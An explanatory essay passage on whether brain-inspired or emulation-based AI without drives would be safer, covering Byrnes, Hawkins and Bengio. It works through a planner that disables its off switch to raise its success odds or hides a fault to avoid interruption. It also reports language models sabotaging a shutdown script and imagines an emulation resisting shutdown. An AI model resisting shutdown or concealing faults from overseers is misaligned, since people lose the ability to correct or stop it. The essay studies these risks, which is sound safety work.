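The second rule is a linear approximation of the first, so the two nearly agree for small portions, and an experiment with single drops could hardly distinguish them. An experimenter would have to offer thirsty animals cues for portions well beyond their needs and see whether the cues lose value. Recording dopamine neurons at the same time would show whether the reward signal starts to fall at the same point. The experimenter would also need to measure each animal's water shortage, because otherwise a low value for seven drops could mean either that the first rule is right or that the animal was not very thirsty.

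## Whether a model without drives would be safer

Some researchers would not add drives to a brain model even if they knew how. They think a system with human knowledge and no wants would be a useful tool with no motive to resist its users. Others think such a system would be dangerous because, without wants, it would also lack kindness. Both groups mostly have future AI in mind, and only some of their arguments apply to a network trained on brain recordings.

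### Intelligence as a map

Jeff Hawkins, founder of the brain research company Numenta, argues for leaving drives out in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*. He says the neocortex learns a model of the world, which has no more goals than a map does. He attributes the fear of death to older parts of the brain and says engineers need not copy them. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in.

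This argument assumes that knowledge is possible without wants, that only something with a want such as fear or ambition would resist people, and that nobody will add such a want to the model later.

There is fair support for the idea that a system can have knowledge without wants. KD kept a normal IQ after strokes took away most of his motivation, although he had acquired his knowledge while he still wanted things. Byrnes, who disagrees with Hawkins about the danger, accepts a version of this point in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. He writes that a cortex without its steering subsystem could do no more than build a model of the world by learning to predict its sensory input. He adds that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games from rewards, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. A network trained on recordings would do better than that, because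 it learns from prediction errors and its forecasts are useful without any reward.

### Giving a predictor a goal

The assumption that resistance requires fear or ambition is much weaker. A user could connect the network to a planner, a program that tries out possible actions on the predictor and picks the one most likely to achieve a goal. Suppose the goal is to complete a week-long experiment, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch the system off. If the planner leaves the off switch alone, its chance of success is

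0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

If the planner disables the switch, the chance is 0.95. It therefore disables the switch, although nothing in the program fears being turned off.

The designer could subtract a penalty of more than 0.095 for touching the switch. The planner would then not touch the switch, but it might prevent the interruption in a way the designer had not penalized, such as hiding a fault that would make someone stop the experiment.

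Byrnes thinks this problem arises mainly when a system has preferences about the state of the world weeks or months ahead, because extra time and resources are useful only for satisfying preferences of that kind. He doesn't consider it inevitable, since people have other kinds of preferences too. In a brain model that answers one question at a time, such as how a depressed patient's brain would respond to a drug, a planner has little to gain from staying switched on.

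He doubts that companies would stop there, because "it's hard to get things done except by wanting things to get done". A firm that avoided giving its AI long-term goals would lose to a less careful competitor. This pressure may be weaker for brain models than for other AI. The sceptical memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) predicts that emulations will never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work.

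Language models offer some evidence about goals without innate drives. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models disabled a shutdown script to finish maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, and that the models complied when told clearly that shutdown took priority. On either interpretation, an assigned task could lead the models to interfere with a shutdown. However, their developers had also rewarded them for solving problems, so they were not trained only to predict text.

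In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to keep the benefits of a system without wants. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. Applying this to a model trained on neural recordings would mean restricting what users could connect it to, because nothing in the network would prevent someone from adding a planner.

### Imitating people who have wants

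A network trained on human recordings would also differ from Hawkins's map because the recorded people had wants. Thirst changes activity in much of the mouse cortex, and fear and ambition may affect activity in the human cortex. The network would learn to predict what a frightened brain does next. If engineers turned those predictions into actions and told the simulated person it was about to be switched off, an accurate network might plead or try to stop them, whether or not it felt anything.

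It might also imitate kindness. Whether that kindness would be reliable depends on where human kindness comes from.

### Kindness as an innate drive

In Byrnes's theory, even compassion ultimately comes from the steering subsystem's rewards. The learning subsystem would work with many other rewards, and nobody yet knows how to write a reward that produces compassion. Someone who copied only the learning subsystem and gave it some other reward would therefore get a capable system that did not care about people.

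In a talk to the AI research group EleutherAI, Byrnes uses high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that intelligence does not require compassion. He says building a system without compassion is "strictly easier", because compassion has to be added. He also thinks developers could reward a machine for almost anything, from inventing better solar cells to raising share prices.

The comparison with sociopaths fits a system that has selfish drives but lacks social ones. Sociopaths want things such as money and excitement, and Byrnes thinks they have some social instincts, though unusual ones. A model with no drives would be more like KD, who did very little. Byrnes and Hawkins could therefore both be right if the danger starts when someone gives the system a goal.

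Byrnes's claim about the source of kindness has some support from rodent studies. Researchers have found groups of hypothalamic cells that control parenting and others that make isolated animals seek company. Byrnes expects the same in people but says he has no complete explanation of human social instincts. He also describes a rival view, associated with the psychologist Steven Pinker, that the brain has genetically specified machinery for understanding other people. If some of that machinery is in the cortex, a cortical model might capture it.

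Human brain damage shows that the cortex matters too. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged before they were 16 months old. Their general intelligence was normal, but they behaved badly towards others and reasoned poorly about moral questions. People with similar damage in adulthood usually still know social rules, even when they stop following them. This fits Byrnes's theory if the cortex has to learn from the steering subsystem's signals, but it also means an intact hypothalamus is not enough for kindness.

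Byrnes doubts that a kind upbringing could replace the drives. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he points out that people who lovingly raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth have sometimes been terribly injured by them.

A model trained on recordings is a different case because it copies what an adult brain has already learned. In a discussion below the essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Byrnes says that a snapshot of a cortex might show what an animal knows but would do little to explain how the animal works out something new. A network fitted to a kind person's cortex could therefore contain that person's habits of kindness, and would keep them if its weights were frozen.

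If the network went on learning without the drives, the habits might fade. In the earlier example of the thirsty mouse, the smell had a value of 0.89 after ten rewarded trials. After ten more trials without water, it would fall to

0.89 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Nobody knows whether human kindness fades this way, and some of it may be habit that no longer needs reward. But anyone who wanted the network to keep learning would have to replace the signals from which it originally learned to care about people.

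### Which part to understand first

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out the steering subsystem before they work out how the cortex learns, ideally long before. If they understand cortical learning first, engineers could build capable systems before anyone knows how to make them compassionate.

Byrnes expects the wrong order because a builder needs a powerful learning method but does not need to know how human compassion works. Someone will therefore look for the learning method, while progress on compassion depends on people choosing to study it. The steering subsystem is also harder to study. Byrnes describes it as a few thousand groups of neurons with separate jobs and estimates that researchers characterise about ten more each year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. He therefore supports mapping the wiring of whole brains, which would show researchers which groups to study first.

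*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that projects aiming at a complete human emulation will first produce partial ones, with some of the brain's abilities but not enough of what makes people humane, and that AI companies could then use these partial results. Flourish, which has reportedly raised $500 million, already wants to find the brain's "core algorithm".

The essay also criticises the use of machine learning to fill gaps in knowledge of the brain, a method that recording-trained models rely on entirely. The argument that an emulation would be safe depends on its being like a person, but each time researchers fill a gap this way, they are likely to find something that works without matching what the brain does. The resulting system might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge. Current benchmarks would not detect this divergence because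 they test forecasts of only a fraction of a second.

The two writers largely agree about projects that aim at full emulation but disagree about the value of studying drives. The essay's author thinks work on reward functions is probably safe but will fail to explain how a mind keeps its values while it changes itself. Byrnes replies that people cannot guarantee stable values in future generations of humans either, and that a good disposition is a reasonable aim.

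The ordering matters less if advanced AI doesn't resemble the brain. An essay in the magazine Asterisk supports Byrnes's theory but concedes that the theory has little to offer AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design.

### Looking for the circuits

The Asterisk essay proposes finding the steering circuits behind human social behaviour and using them to guide the design of rewards for AI. This proposal faces the earlier problem of unlabelled codes, because nothing marks a cortical pattern as standing for a friend.

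Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits, mainly in and around the striatum, that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from activity in the learning subsystem. It begins with many inputs and strengthens those that improve its predictions. On this theory, for example, a baby laughs when tickled because circuits in the hypothalamus detect a hint of danger in a safe situation. The assessor for laughter learns which cortical patterns tend to come before a laugh. Years later, a joke can produce similar patterns and trigger a laugh, even though the hypothalamus can't understand jokes.

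Researchers could look for something similar by training a network to predict hypothalamic activity from cortical activity. The fitted network would in effect label the cortical patterns that go with each drive. Training it would require recordings from both regions at once during a wide range of social situations, and no such human dataset exists.

The essay's best example of a reward that depends on learning comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an adult's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out better or worse than expected. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate. The songbird example shows that a brain can reward an animal for matching something it has learned, but copying a song is much simpler than caring about a friend.

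Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, make a similar case for new brain maps. They complain that existing maps cover pieces of mammalian cortex but omit the deep structures most relevant to reward and social behaviour. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, covers more approaches, including inferring what the brain is trained to optimise, building digital twins of animals, and training AI systems on brain data.

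The Asterisk essay warns that Byrnes's account is not fully worked out, and that testing it without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". It adds that even a complete understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a machine far more intelligent than a person.

### Fear, status and selective copying

A faithful copy of human drives would include the unpleasant ones. A model with a human fear of death would have a reason to resist being switched off even when it had no task to finish. A model that cared about status might resent taking orders. Byrnes rejects simple copying for this reason and suggests removing drives such as rage and the lust for power. He thinks the circuits for compassion and for enjoying other people's misfortune are separate, so engineers could strengthen the first and weaken the second.

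But he expects side effects, and allows that some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. Cao and colleagues' study of mice shows how this could happen. The hunger that made the mice attack pups acted on a brain region that is also important for parenting. A designer who treated hunger and parenting as separate modules would miss this connection.

Editing also weakens the best argument for copying people, which is that researchers could predict an exact copy's behaviour by looking at humans. If they change its drives, or raise it without a human body, they need a theory of how drives and experience combine to produce adult values. Byrnes compares this missing theory to an unwritten textbook.

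Even an accurate copy of a decent person might not stay decent. An emulation that could think faster and alter itself would have unusual power, and the essay on whole brain emulation warns that this could corrupt it. According to the 2026 memo, small errors in the rules by which neurons change over hours and days could also alter an emulation's emotional regulation and personality, much as long-term drug use can. The writer considers the safety case for emulations weak, and does not think they would obviously be more trustworthy than other AI.

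### Whether the model could suffer

Drives might also give a model the capacity to suffer. If suffering consists of unpleasant feelings tied to unmet needs, leaving the drives out could prevent it. Byrnes doubts that designers would have this choice, because he thinks brain-like AI would be conscious however they designed its motives, though he says he has not thought much about the ethics. Seth thinks consciousness may depend on living material. If so, a program on a computer could not suffer, with or without drives.

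If a model could feel its drives, how researchers set them would matter a great deal. For example, the simulated mouse described earlier, whose thirst stayed the same however much it drank, would never feel relief.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that developers should avoid both building AI that threatens people and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Removing a model's wish to survive would reduce the first danger. But if the model's interests mattered morally, its makers would also have removed its reason to object to being switched off, so its lack of objection would not show that switching it off was harmless.
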